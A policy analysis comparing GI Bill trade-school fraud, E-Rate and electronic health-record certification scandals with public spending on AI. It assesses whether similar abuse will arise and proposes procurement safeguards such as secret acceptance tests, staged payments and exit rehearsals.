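In both training programmes the student picks the course and the public pays most or all of the bill. As under the GI Bill, Workforce Pell has states approve the courses, through their governors, while the federal government pays for them. A governor who approves courses leniently brings federal money into the state, and any savings from being strict go to Washington. The resemblance is partly inherited, as Veterans Education Success' *Lessons for Title IV from an Analysis of GI Bill Outcomes* (2025) traces today's student aid to a 1972 decision to copy the GI Bill's model of aid that follows the student, without any strong control on prices.

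VET TEC's payment method is closer to the GI Bill's than Workforce Pell's is, because the VA sends tuition straight to the school and the veteran owes nothing. Unlike the GI Bill, VET TEC holds back half the money until there is a result. Workforce Pell is the greater worry if its approvals turn out to be lax, because its new short courses draw on the much larger Pell programme. VET TEC is capped at 4,000 students a year, which would come to about $37 million at the pilot's median tuition of $9,194.

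Computing credits share the GI Bill's payment arrangement. The user pays nothing or only part of the price, and the supplier may collect public money for every hour of use. But reviewers usually look at each project before granting free time, whereas the VA did not review veterans' reasons for choosing most courses. The machines also record their use. India's discount is closer to the GI Bill than the American pilot is, because private suppliers earn more when approved users rent more.

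Research grants resemble the GI Bill least, because agency officials choose the company and the project, and no student or customer decides which seller receives the public money. But as under the GI Bill, checks are stronger before payment than after it, and it is hard to tell a dishonest failure from an honest one.

Research grants nevertheless have a longer record of fraud here than VET TEC, with 37 schemes against one guilty plea. SBIR is four decades old and spends more in a month than the VET TEC pilot spent in five years, so it has had far more opportunity for fraud. The ranking measures how closely each channel resembles the GI Bill, so a low-ranked channel can still lose a great deal of money to fraud.

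## Whether the precedent carries over to AI, premise by premise

Training subsidies resemble the GI Bill more closely than other public money for AI does, but a resemblance alone is a poor reason to expect the same abuse. The argument for expecting it has four premises:

1. Weak checks drew bad schools to the GI Bill, so the abuse was not only a matter of bad people.
2. Five conditions let this happen. The user did not pay, competition did not hold down the price, quality was hard to see, the approving agency had too few staff, and the money arrived in a sudden rush.
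3. Some public money for AI meets these conditions.
4. AI sellers can enter the market as easily as trade schools did.

Therefore we should expect similar abuse in the parts of AI spending that meet the conditions.

The conclusion is a prediction, so the premises need only be likely, but each faces a serious objection. Two later US programmes help in judging them, because they paid for things more like software than a shoe repair course is. E-Rate subsidises internet access in schools, and a programme that began in 2009 paid doctors to adopt electronic health records.

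### Why colleges behaved better

Colleges took in more than two million veterans under the same payment rule as the trade schools and drew far fewer complaints. If weak checks caused the abuse, colleges should have cheated too, so perhaps the trade schools' owners made the difference.

Owners' dishonesty can't explain the timing of the abuse, though. Most of the for-profit schools on the 1950 lists had opened since 1944. Americans can't have become much less honest in those years, but more of them had a reason to open a school. Not all the schools that cheated were new, either. The Burnham beauty school had been in business for years before it billed the VA for models it had never paid. And fee-paying students, rather than VA oversight, had kept most colleges' prices in line.

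The current GI Bill has a similar split between for-profit and public colleges. Veterans Education Success summarises a federal study of outcomes for 2.7 million people who used the benefit. Completion rates at for-profit colleges were 15 percent lower than at public ones, even after adjusting for differences between the veterans, and the for-profit students later earned less. For-profit colleges still charged the VA more, nearly double for two-year degrees. The adjustment can't remove every difference between the students, but the gap is what one would expect if the same benefit works worse at schools with more reason to exploit it.

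The first premise therefore holds in a narrower form. Weak checks did most of their damage where a school could live on public money and lose little by closing. In this respect, an AI company with thousands of private customers is more like a college, while a start-up that sells only to school districts is more like a trade school.

### E-Rate and the five conditions

All five conditions were present at the trade schools, so the GI Bill alone cannot show which of them mattered. Perhaps free tuition caused most of the harm, in which case a programme would be safe if users had to pay something and sellers had to compete on price.

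E-Rate was designed along those lines. In 1996 Congress ordered cheaper telecommunications for schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the industry's regulator, set up the programme, and a nonprofit company called USAC runs it. The money comes from a fee on phone companies, which they usually pass on to their customers. The subsidy covers 20 to 90 percent of the cost, with the highest rates for poor and rural schools, and the school pays the rest. A school must publish what it wants, wait at least 28 days for bids, and choose the most cost-effective one. USAC then pays the subsidy straight to the seller, as the VA paid the trade schools.

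The E-Rate program was abused anyway. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Waste, Fraud, and Abuse Concerns with the E-Rate Program* (2005), a bipartisan staff report, describes a network for Puerto Rico's 1,540 public schools. USAC paid two companies $101.2 million for it over three years. When the committee's staff visited in 2003, they found $23.5 million of equipment in a warehouse, including about 73,000 wireless cards still in their wrapping. The sellers had billed for the equipment as installed. USAC had also paid about $43 million for internet service that almost no pupils could use because the schools had too few computers. Education officials in Puerto Rico had certified that they had the resources to use the network, and USAC took their word for it.

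A user who pays a small share has only a weak reason to refuse a bad purchase. With a 90 percent subsidy, a $1,000 piece of equipment costs the school $100, so the school gains from any such purchase it values at more than $100. Sellers could remove even that weak reason by inflating the bill and waiving the school's share. Suppose a job is worth $900,000. The seller charges $1 million, collects $900,000 from the programme and waives the school's $100,000. The school gets the work free, and the programme pays $90,000 more than the $810,000 it should have paid.

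The committee found that NEC Business Network Solutions, part of a large electronics group, and a partner company had done this in Michigan and South Carolina. In the Michigan district, E-Rate money also paid for an $800,000 television studio, which the rules did not allow.

Competition also failed, because NEC's subsidiary and other firms agreed in advance who would win contracts and submitted false bids. San Francisco's school district requested $6.8 million in 1999 and $112 million in 2000. USAC approved $48.7 million of the $112 million even though its reviewers had noticed an altered budget document. The fraud collapsed because a new superintendent, Arlene Ackerman, thought the applications looked odd, turned down the money and called the FBI. In 2004, NEC's subsidiary pleaded guilty to wire fraud and breaking competition law and agreed to pay $20.7 million.

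The committee chose these cases because something had gone wrong, so they do not show how common abuse was. The FCC's inspector general had reviewed 135 audits of schools and school districts. Of these, 48 found significant problems and another 22 found lesser ones, but the audits were not a random sample either. Some districts used the programme well. Philadelphia asked only for what its technology plan required each year, and used local money to buy computers and train teachers.

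E-Rate had the other three GI Bill conditions. The money came quickly, with $1.7 billion in the first year, when public schools were spending about $3.3 billion a year on computing of all kinds. USAC could not easily tell from its office whether a school was using what it had bought. The overseers were also short of staff. The inspector general testified that a reliable sample of about 240 audits would cost some $12 million. That is roughly half of one percent of the programme's annual limit and about an eighth of what USAC had paid for Puerto Rico's network.

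E-Rate therefore corrects the second premise, because it shows that abuse does not require all five conditions. Small user payments and bidding requirements offer little protection if nobody checks that the payments and bids are real.

### Competition and expert buyers

The third premise is that some public money for AI meets the conditions. Agencies that buy AI under contract usually invite bids, employ engineers and use the product themselves. Neither a veteran choosing a radio course nor the VA official who paid for it had any of these advantages.

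This difference is the main reason to expect less abuse in a well-run federal purchase than in the trade schools. But many buyers of AI are school districts and towns, which may have no AI specialist. Even the large Los Angeles district bought a chatbot from AllHere shortly before the company went bankrupt. Organisations can also overrule their own experts, as when the Pentagon kept buying from Rhombus Power despite critical assessments by military staff.

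Bids also help only if the buyer decides what it needs before choosing a seller. In 2001 the school district in El Paso, Texas, picked IBM as its "strategic" technology partner. IBM's consultant then prepared the papers for the district's E-Rate application, and the district did not compare prices for the products in it. USAC approved $65.7 million for El Paso, which had received $1.4 million the year before. IBM promoted the arrangement elsewhere, and 21 districts made similar applications. After an anonymous letter about El Paso, USAC looked more closely and rejected about $517 million of these requests because the districts had broken the bidding rules by choosing IBM before any price competition took place.

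The table sets the GI Bill and E-Rate beside two kinds of AI spending.

| Condition | GI Bill trade schools | E-Rate | AI courses with federal aid | AI products under contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's share of the cost | Nothing | 10 to 80 percent | Nothing, or what the grant leaves unpaid | The agency pays in full and usually uses the product |
| Price competition | Little | Required, sometimes faked | Mostly above the level of the grant | Common, except in direct awards |
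| How the payer learns about quality | Rarely did | By visiting the school | From job and earnings records, months or years later | By testing the product |
| Staffing of the approver | Too few | Too few in the early years | Too few in the VA's pilot, unknown for state governors | Varies by agency |
| Sudden money | Yes | Yes | Yes, for short courses from 2026 | Yes, with $1.7 billion in one 2025 law |

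Federally aided courses in AI skills come close to meeting all five conditions, though their job and earnings tests are a real improvement on the 1940s. Contracts meet fewer of the conditions, and the worst cases will probably be those that small public bodies award without competition. The third premise requires only that some of the money meet the conditions, and it is hard to deny that training subsidies do.

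Approvers do improve. GAO's *Federal Awards* (2025) checked five federal programmes for nine practices that help to prevent fraud, such as assessing risks and following up audits. Only E-Rate had written procedures for all nine. Among the other four, the fund that subsidises American semiconductor factories had not documented whether it should look for overpayments after making payments, though it has since recorded its reasons for not doing so. The review covered written procedures, so it does not show that E-Rate now catches more fraud. E-Rate also improved slowly. According to GAO, the FCC provided a comprehensive assessment of the programme's fraud risks in October 2023, some 25 years after the first payments. New AI programmes could copy these procedures from the start, but if money is paid out in a rush, most of it may be gone before an agency learns from its own mistakes.

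### Software tests and the eClinicalWorks certificate

Software is also much easier to judge than teaching. An inspector who wants to know whether a year-long mechanics course works has to wait a year and then follow the graduates. A buyer can put a thousand questions to a chatbot in an afternoon and compare the answers with those of a rival product. If AI quality is that easy to see, an important condition for the GI Bill abuses is missing.

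The health records programme used tests of this kind. Under a 2009 law, the government paid doctors and hospitals that adopted certified software for patients' records and followed the rules for using it. To be certified, a product had to pass a test by an approved independent body, and its seller had to declare that it met the government's criteria. The money went to the user, as it did under the 1952 GI Bill, and the user chose the product.

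One of the largest sellers, eClinicalWorks, allegedly cheated on the test. To pass, its software had to retrieve any drug code from a complete standard database. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, the company instead typed the 16 codes that the test required directly into the program. The government also alleged that the software sometimes failed to check for dangerous drug combinations and did not accurately record what its users did. In 2017 the company and several of its staff settled for $155 million without any finding of liability.

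The testers could have caught this trick easily. If they had drawn 16 codes at random from the full list and kept them secret, a program containing only the 16 expected codes would almost certainly have failed. Finding smaller gaps takes a longer test. A program that held 90 percent of the codes would pass a random 16-code test about one time in five, but a 50-code test only about once in 200 attempts. Each extra code would add very little work for the tester. The objection therefore partly holds, because the certificate failed due to a predictable test, and the testers could feasibly have used a better one.

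AI products are harder to keep track of than a list of drug codes, however. A seller may replace the underlying model or change its instructions a month after the test and keep the same product name. If the seller updates the product every month and the buyer tests it once a year, the buyer has tested one version in twelve. A trade school could also change its teachers after the state approved the school, but students would have noticed. The buyer of a chatbot may not notice a change until the answers get worse.

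A test also covers only what its designers thought to include. A chatbot might answer all the district's questions about bus times correctly but give bad advice to a pupil in distress. Because testing is cheap, a buyer can judge the quality of AI more easily than that of a 1940s trade course, provided that the buyer keeps the questions secret, repeats the test after updates and tests the uses that matter. A seller whose buyer does none of this is in much the same position as a trade school that had already won approval.

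The health records case also weakens the idea that a buyer can rely on other customers' judgement. Doctors had chosen eClinicalWorks in an open market, but the software allegedly did not meet the rules for moving patients' records to a rival product, which makes switching harder. The company also allegedly paid customers to promote it, $392,000 in all according to Healthcare Dive, so a buyer who asked them for a reference would have heard from people with a reason to praise the product.

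Brendan Delaney, a software technician at a New York City health agency, exposed the problem. He sued on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act and received about $30 million of the settlement. His reward was larger than many AI companies' public contracts, which suggests the government will pay a lot for information it should have gotten from its own test.

### Reputation and ease of entry

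The fourth premise, that AI sellers can enter the market as easily as trade schools did, looks wrong for the companies that build the leading models. They need enormous sums for computing. Most of their income comes from customers who can go elsewhere, so a scandal over a school contract could cost them far more than the contract was worth.

A company can sell AI without building a model. It can rent one from a large developer, write some instructions and a web page, and offer the result under its own name. A trade school in 1946 needed at least a room, some tools and a teacher. Most firms in the Brookings count of federal AI contracts held only one or two, so small sellers do reach public buyers, though many of them may be old companies with a new product.

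Companies that enter the market may still fail to get public money. The VA turned down most applications to its technology-course pilot, and federal contractors face more paperwork than a new trade school did in 1946. Sellers may face few such obstacles when a city can sign a small contract without inviting bids. The premise is therefore plausible for small sellers to local government and for new training providers, but weak for firms with the largest federal contracts.

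Most of the companies in the E-Rate scandals were not new, so the absence of new entrants is only partly reassuring. IBM had received more than $832 million for E-Rate work, more than any other seller of school networks. A company with a reputation to protect has a reason not to vanish, but it can still overcharge a customer who will never find out.

A long lawsuit against Wisconsin Bell, a subsidiary of AT&T, was about the prices it charged schools under the E-Rate program. *United States of America ex rel. Todd Heath v. Wisconsin Bell, Inc* (2025), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin, explains that E-Rate sellers had to certify that they were charging schools the lowest rate they charged similar customers for similar services. The "customary cost" rule of 1944 also relied on prices that other customers paid. A school usually cannot see what other customers pay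 for phone lines, so it has to trust the seller.

Todd Heath, a telecommunications auditor, sued Wisconsin Bell in 2008, alleging that it had overcharged schools and libraries. The company argued that the False Claims Act didn't cover E-Rate money because it came from phone companies. According to SCOTUSblog, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in February 2025 because the Treasury had moved more than $100 million into the fund. Bloomberg Law's *Wisconsin Bell to Pay $55 Million False Claims Act Settlement* (2026) reported that the company agreed to settle in March 2026, 18 years after Heath sued. The $55 million includes $25 million in lawyers' fees, and the settlement is subject to the government's approval.

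An established company does at least still have money when the case ends. The government could collect from eClinicalWorks, NEC's subsidiary and Wisconsin Bell, but Los Angeles has little hope of recovering anything from AllHere. In AI spending, small new sellers are therefore more likely to take the money and collapse, as the trade schools did, while large ones are more likely to overcharge for years and settle.

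### What the abuse cost and what the money bought

A programme can suffer a lot of abuse and still be worthwhile. The best-known case for the GI Bill comes from *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of Government Investment in Post-Secondary Education* (1988), a study for a subcommittee of Congress's Joint Economic Committee. The Labor Party, a small American party, reproduces the study's figures in praise of the Act. In 1952 dollars, sending veterans to college cost $7.0 billion, and their extra education added $35.6 billion to national output and $12.8 billion to federal tax revenue. Adding the two benefits gives the often-quoted return of $6.90 for each dollar spent.

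That figure counts some of the money twice, because people pay taxes out of the extra output. Without the double counting, the return is about $5.10 for each dollar. The Treasury alone got back about $1.80. Both figures depend on how much of the veterans' education the GI Bill caused, since many would have gone to college anyway.

Bound and Turner (1999) estimated this in *Going to War and Going to College* by comparing men with different birth dates, the method Althoff and Szerman later used. More than three-quarters of white men born between 1920 and mid-1926 served in the Second World War, but the share fell steeply for men born later, who reached 18 as the war was ending.

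Veterans had 0.4 to 0.5 more years of college than other men of the same age, but that comparison is misleading because the forces had rejected many men who were already less likely to go to college. Comparing men born at different dates between 1923 and 1928 gave a gain of only about 0.15 years, which is probably too low because some of the younger men served in Korea and got benefits of their own. After allowing for Korea, Bound and Turner preferred an estimate of 0.23 to 0.28 extra years of college for each veteran, and a rise of 5 to 6 percentage points in the share who finished a degree. That rise is an increase of about a third in the graduation rate, much less than the near doubling that Althoff and Szerman found, so these estimates are sensitive to which groups researchers compare.

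The estimate covers only white men and combines the effect of the benefits with that of the war. It also measures the effect of one more man becoming a veteran, but sending millions of men to college at once may have raised tuition and lowered what graduates earned, which would make the overall gain smaller.

The two studies can be roughly checked against each other. If each of the 15.4 million veterans gained a quarter of a year, the total was about 3.9 million extra years of college. The congressional study's $35.6 billion is then about $9,200 for each extra year, or about $260 a year over a 35-year career. A typical man earned around $3,000 a year in the early 1950s, so this would be a believable raise of about 9 percent. But older veterans used the benefit less than the young men in Bound and Turner's sample, so the true number of extra years was probably smaller. If it was half as large,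 each extra year would have had to raise pay by about 18 percent, which is much harder to believe. The $35.6 billion is therefore probably too high, but even half that gain would be more than twice what college for veterans cost.

The study measured only the gains from college, which took a little under half of the education programme's money, while most of the abuse was below college level. The gains therefore do not excuse the trade schools. Stricter checks on new trade schools would hardly have affected the colleges, so the country could have had most of the measured gain with less of the abuse. The checks would mainly have hurt veterans who wanted to learn a trade and had no established school nearby with room for them.

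The likely loss on AI contracts is uncertain by a factor of twenty or more. According to the VA, the fraud that investigators proved in the current GI Bill came to less than 0.3 percent of spending. GAO estimates that the federal government as a whole loses 3 to 7 percent of its spending commitments to fraud. Agencies have been committing $2.9 billion a year to AI contracts. They would lose under $9 million of that a year at the VA's rate, and about $90 million to $200 million at GAO's. Neither rate was measured on AI contracts, and agencies can also waste money without fraud, for example by buying products that their staff never use.

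E-Rate, which subsidized schools' internet access, is a better guide to what public money for technology buys when most sellers deliver. In Education Next's *World Wide Wonder?*, the economists Austan Goolsbee and Jonathan Guryan compared how fast access grew at California schools with high and low subsidy rates. They studied California because it was the only state with good records of schools' internet access from before the subsidy. By the 2000–01 school year, 66 percent of classrooms at a typical school were online, compared with an estimated 40 percent without the subsidy, and poor schools gained the most.

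But test scores did not rise in any of the six subjects they examined, either one or two years later. For a typical district, they could rule out a gain of more than a tenth of a standard deviation, which is small by the usual standards in education. Students may have gained skills that the tests did not cover, or the benefits may have taken longer to appear. Teachers may also have left the new connections unused, since only a third felt well prepared to use computers and the internet in class.

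*The Benefits from Bundling Demand in K-12 Broadband Procurement* (2024) reports that 74 percent of school districts met the FCC's target speed in 2023, up from 8 percent in 2015, although some of that improvement would have happened anyway as the technology got cheaper. According to AEI, a think tank critical of the programme, the FCC has never studied whether the spending improved students' learning.

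## Supervision that would fit public spending on AI

Federal agencies face stricter rules when buying AI than the VA had in 1946. They are supposed to test products using data the seller has not seen. But the rules cover only federal purchases, so they don't apply to the training courses and school-district contracts that most resemble the GI Bill.

### The rules in force in late 2026

On 3 April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued two memoranda, M-25-22 on buying AI and M-25-21 on using it. No title on the White House's list of OMB memoranda up to late June 2026 suggests that either has been replaced. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes the two memoranda as keeping much of the Biden administration's approach.

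Under M-25-22, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), agencies must test the products on offer "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing one. The contract must let the agency evaluate the product regularly afterwards, for example every three or six months. The agency should use data that resembles real use and that the seller cannot see. It may let the seller run the tests but must then supervise them closely. These rules apply to contracts opened to offers since the end of September 2025, and to older contracts when agencies renew them.

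An official in a hurry can decide that a test is not practicable. The memorandum also exempts intelligence agencies, national security systems, AI bought for basic research, and common commercial products with some AI built in, such as word processors. The Defense Department accounted for nearly all the potential value in the Brookings contract count, so the national security exemption could leave much of the money outside the memorandum's rules, though not every military purchase is for a national security system.

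M-25-21 requires testing before use only for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Software that decides benefit claims would qualify, but a chatbot that gives out office hours probably would not. Small pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements. If the agency has no access to the model itself, OMB lets it give the seller the test data and collect the results. That fits badly with M-25-22, since a seller who has the test data can tailor its software to pass, as eClinicalWorks allegedly did with its 16 drug codes.

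Later additions have dealt more with the content of AI models' answers than with whether a product does its job. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) directed agencies to write accuracy and political neutrality into contracts for language models by March 2026, and to let staff report answers that break these principles. Sellers must supply user guides and their models' scores on standard tests, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. The Pentagon issued its own purchasing guidance on the same principles in October 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

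A new contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA) is more useful against a bad seller. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may run automated assessments of a language model and suspend its use at any time. The seller has seven days to report a change that makes the model's answers materially worse. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and covers AI-enabled document tools, some of which M-25-22 leaves out. But the seller decides whether a change is big enough to report, and the right to suspend use does not by itself let the government stop paying.

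Canada's approach is close to M-25-21. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers software that makes federal decisions about people, or helps officials make them. A department must publish an impact assessment, check the data for bias before launch and monitor the results afterwards. The checks are required before launch, not before purchase, so a department may already have paid for a product that fails them.

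| Rule | Testing before purchase | Monitoring afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-22, on buying AI | Required where practicable | The contract must allow it |
| M-25-21, on using AI | None, but high-impact AI needs a test before use | Required for high-impact AI |
| OMB's 2025 rules on language models | Sellers supply documents and scores | Staff can report bad answers |
| GSA's contract clause | None in Will's account | The government may test, and sellers must report a decline |
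| Canada's directive | None, but departments must check data before launch | Required |

None of the US rules covers research grants, computing credits or training subsidies, and none binds a city or a school district, so they would not have applied to the Los Angeles chatbot or to Evolv's scanners in schools. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) found that even in federal purchases, agencies and sellers have trouble working out at what stage they should assess the risks.

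### The GI Bill's safeguards in AI terms

Congress first tested trade schools by whether anyone outside the GI Bill programme would pay for their courses. To apply the same test to AI, an agency could ask a seller for a full list of customers, pick several at random, and ask them what they paid and whether they still use the product. The agency should pick the customers itself because a seller might have paid some of them to promote its product, as eClinicalWorks allegedly did.

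An AI seller can fake a private customer more neatly than the lawn-care school in New Hampshire did. It could sell a friendly company a $100,000 subscription and buy $100,000 of "consulting" in return, and neither would lose more than some tax. An agency would have to see the payments in both directions to notice. Customers who spend other public money should not count toward the test. Requiring private customers also suits some products badly, since even an honest seller of missile forecasts may have none.

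The customer list would also show whether public buyers pay more than private ones. M-25-22 suggests that agencies could favour sellers with uniform, public prices. A seller can get around this by publishing a high price that its private customers never pay, or by selling agencies a "government edition" that has no private equivalent. Extra security costs money, so a higher price for a government edition does not prove overcharging, but the seller should be able to price the security separately.

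A very low price can also mislead. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year of access for $1 through OneGov, GSA's programme of government-wide deals. An agency whose staff depend on a product would find it hard to refuse next year's price. GAO has warned of hidden costs in the OneGov AI deals, according to GovCIO Media. Agencies should therefore compare costs over several years. They could also compare contracts with one another, since OMB's *Reinforcing Transparency, Accountability, and Oversight of Federal Technology* (2026) has them report technology contracts centrally and treat purchasing data as shared.

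The E-Rate scandals showed that sellers will waive a buyer's share of the cost if nobody checks. An auditor should look for the payment in the bank's records, not the seller's invoice. The buyer's share must also come from money it could have spent on something else. A school district that has to spend a technology grant by June gives up nothing by spending it on a bad product.

A small pilot before a large award limits the loss if the product fails. If a district plans to spend $5 million on a type of product that fails one time in five, its expected waste is $1 million. A $200,000 pilot that catches three failures in four would cut the expected waste to $250,000, or $450,000 including the pilot. On a $300,000 contract, the same pilot would prevent only $45,000 of expected waste, so small contracts need a cheaper trial. A seller can make a pilot look good by having engineers correct the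 answers by hand, or by using a better model than it will supply later. The contract should require the seller to deliver the version it piloted, and the buyer should set the pass mark and end date before the pilot starts.

Payment on results works only if the test is hard to fool. Suppose a chatbot sells for $1 million, and the buyer holds back part of the price until it passes an acceptance test. A working chatbot costs $600,000 to build and passes 95 percent of the time. A sham costs $50,000 and passes 5 percent of the time. The honest seller earns more on average than the cheat only if the buyer holds back more than about 61 percent of the price. If the sham can pass half the time, the cheat earns more even if the buyer holds back the full price.

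Sellers can also choose a measure that makes their results look good. A company paid for each question its chatbot "resolves" may count a question as resolved when the user gave up and closed the window. The buyer has to count the resolved questions itself, or ask a sample of users whether they got an answer.

Unannounced tests on the buyer's own data are the best of these safeguards for software. But most AI products run on the seller's computers, so the seller sees the test questions and may correct only those answers before the next test. The buyer therefore needs new questions each time, and should send them from ordinary staff accounts, mixed in with normal work. Otherwise the seller could recognise the test and switch to a better model until the test ends, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to run cleaner during emissions tests.

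The VA had no plan for the students of a school that closed. M-25-22 does better by requiring contracts to protect against dependence on one seller, for example through a right to move data elsewhere. But a promise to hand over data is of little use once a company is bankrupt and has dismissed its engineers. A buyer can test its ability to leave by exporting its records once a year and loading them into another product. GSA's clause also limits what a seller owes toward the cost of shutting down a system to 25 percent of the order when the contract is terminated for the seller's fault. An agency with a fragile seller could instead require a bond, as agencies often do for public construction, so that an insurer pays if the company fails. The insurer would then have a reason to examine the company first.

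### The False Claims Act and the odds of paying

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 because suppliers were cheating the Union army. Today anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $29,000 for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth but not an honest mistake. A whistleblower who sues on the government's behalf usually gets 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the government takes over the case, and 25 to 30 percent if it does not. Brendan Delaney received $30 million, about 19 percent of the eClinicalWorks settlement.

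Leaving per-claim penalties aside, a seller who gains $1 million from false claims risks paying $3 million, so the expected payment exceeds the gain only if the chance of having to pay is more than one in three. A seller who spends money keeping up the deception gains less than the government loses, so a somewhat smaller chance would deter him. But if only one cheat in ten paid, damages would have to be ten times the loss to deter cheating.

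The lawn-care school's vice president settled for $200,000, though triple damages on the $1.2 million she certified would have been $3.6 million. At that rate, cheating would be profitable even if the government caught everyone. The settlement resolved allegations that no court had tested, and prosecutors often accept less to avoid the risk of losing or because a defendant has no more to give. Both can be good reasons in a single case, but they let a fly-by-night owner count on a reduced settlement in advance. Prison may deter such an owner more, but prosecutors would have to prove the crime beyond reasonable doubt.

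The Act also requires a false statement. If a contract promises only "an AI-powered assistant", the seller can deliver almost any chatbot and bill for it truthfully. A prosecutor has more to use if the seller must certify an error rate on a named test and gives a false figure. A good acceptance test therefore stops payment for a bad product and makes it easier to prove that the seller lied about it.

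Small contracts get the least protection. If a company cheated an agency of $300,000, a whistleblower with a 20 percent share of triple damages would receive $180,000. If the case settled at the lawn-care school's rate, the share would be $10,000, and few employees would risk their careers for that. School districts spending their own money cannot use the federal Act and depend on state laws, which exist in some states, including California.

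### Forged documents and faster checking

Prosecutors and auditors rely heavily on documents, and AI has made convincing ones easy to produce. In August 2026 the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes between agencies and contractors, found that a contractor fighting the VA over a terminated contract may have used the chatbot Grok to alter financial statements. If the VA had not noticed the changes, it would have faced a claim inflated by more than $1.1 million, according to Washington Technology's *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents* (2026). A legal expert quoted there called the government "fully unprepared" for such fraud, though one case is thin support for so broad a claim. The alteration also matters more than the tool, since the managers of StoneMakers Academy were altering spreadsheets before chatbots like Grok existed.

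In Poland, a company bidding for work from Kraków's provincial roads authority submitted a 280-page defence of its unusually low price. A rival's lawyer said the defence cited tax rulings that did not exist. The national appeal body confirmed that AI had written parts of the bidder's documents and that they contained false information, according to the trade site Construction Kenya. GAO, which also hears complaints from losing bidders in the US, devoted three pages of one decision to warning a company and its lawyer about incorrect citations (the law firm PilieroMazza's *Beware the “Hallmarks” of AI*).

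In all three disputes, somebody had a good reason to read the documents closely, but nobody has such a reason to study a monthly invoice or a training school's list of graduates with jobs. The remedy is to get the evidence from someone the seller does not control, such as a tax office, the company whose machines ran the computing, or a bank, which can tell whether a bank statement is forged.

AI also changes how often a company must win to live on research proposals. The imaginary owner who spent $4,000 on each proposal, for a chance at $60,000 in salary and profit, had to win one in fifteen to break even. If AI cuts the cost to $400, one in 150 is enough. Reviewers would then receive many more weak proposals, so the new limits on proposals per company seem wiser now than they would have a few years ago. A polished demonstration has also become cheaper to build, so it is weaker evidence that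 a seller has a working product or a team to support it.

Agencies have started using AI in purchasing, which has its own risks. Robles (2026), in *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?*, reported on a contractor's lawsuit alleging that the Army inappropriately used AI in deciding a $450 million award. The allegation may be wrong, but an evaluator who relies on software without checking its reasons against the bid could reject an honest seller as easily as accept a bad one.

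Whistleblowers are using AI to search public spending data for signs of fraud. Law360's *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* describes a flood of new complaints, some of them possibly false. Many would be false because even a fairly accurate search can flag more honest firms than cheats. Suppose 100 of 10,000 contractors cheat, and a search flags 90 percent of the cheats and 5 percent of the honest firms. Only 90 of the 585 firms it flags are cheats. That list is still a far better place to start than the full one, provided investigators treat a flag as a reason to look and not as a finding. The Justice Department has to investigate every whistleblower's complaint, so a flood of weak ones takes time away from strong ones. Public data also reveals some kinds of fraud better than others. It can show two suppliers at one address, but it took a technician who used the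 eClinicalWorks software to see what was wrong with it.

### The cost of checking

How much to spend on checking depends on how much fraud there is, and official totals are a poor guide. GSA claimed in 2026 to have found $13 billion in fraud. Wakeman (2026), in *GSA's $13 billion fraud claim relies on cases predating task force*, reported that the settlements GSA cited totaled $117 million, less than 1 percent of the claim, and that at least one case predated the Trump administration.

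Settlements are usually smaller than losses, so the $117 million does not disprove the claim. But if the government recovered about 2 percent of the losses in these cases, as it did from StoneMakers' managers, the losses would be about $6 billion, and the other $7 billion would need separate evidence. Counting the full value of every suspect contract can inflate a total like this. Agencies that want credit for fighting fraud have a reason to publish a high number, just as the VA had a reason to stress that its proven losses were under 0.3 percent of spending.

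Testing need not be expensive. The Brookings study found about 700 federal AI contracts a year. If two people spent two weeks testing each product, the work would take about 60 full-time staff. At $200,000 each, they would cost $12 million a year, or 0.4 percent of what agencies have been committing to these contracts. Complex military systems would need far more testing, and simple subscriptions less.

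Finding those people is harder than paying for them, especially for a town that buys one AI product every few years. Small public bodies could share tests, since a chatbot that fails in one district will often fail in the next. The federal government does little to help them. Under M-25-22, GSA was to build an online collection of contract language, tools and negotiated prices, but only executive branch agencies can use it. Opening it to states and school districts and adding test results would be one of the cheapest improvements. Sellers would object that published results reveal their weaknesses to competitors, and buyers would have to keep the test questions secret.

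Delay is also a drawback. A year-long evaluation of an AI product may leave only outdated versions to choose from, and in the meantime the public goes without something that might work well. The waiting periods of 1949 and 1952 had the same problem, and they are the GI Bill safeguard least suited to AI, because a two-year-old company can sell a product that it made last month.

Most safeguards also favour large, established sellers. A start-up may be unable to wait for 61 percent of its price, buy a bond or name twenty private customers. GSA signed its first direct OneGov contract with a small business only in October 2026 (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*). PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, asked GSA to lighten the burdens in its draft AI clause, which it thought could fall unevenly. The concern is reasonable, though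 PSC's members would gain from lighter rules. Agencies can reduce the problem by paying in stages, so that a small company gets paid for passing an early test. Testing the product is also fairer to newcomers than testing the company, and IBM's part in the E-Rate scandals shows that a company's size guarantees little.

### Matching the measures to the money

The measures fit the channels of public money differently.

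| Channel | Measures that fit well | Measures that fit badly |
|---|---|---|
| Federal contracts | Secret tests before acceptance and after updates, staged payment, a rehearsed exit | A fixed share of private customers, where there is no private market |
| Contracts with towns and school districts | A small pilot, shared test results, a right to cancel | A testing team for each buyer |
| Training subsidies | Students who pay the same price themselves, payment based on earnings records, surprise visits | Job reports that the school collects |
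| Computing credits | A share paid by the user, small first allocations, usage records sent straight to the agency | Comparing the user's price with private prices |
| Research grants | A small first award, limits on proposals, checks on payroll and location | Payment only for success |

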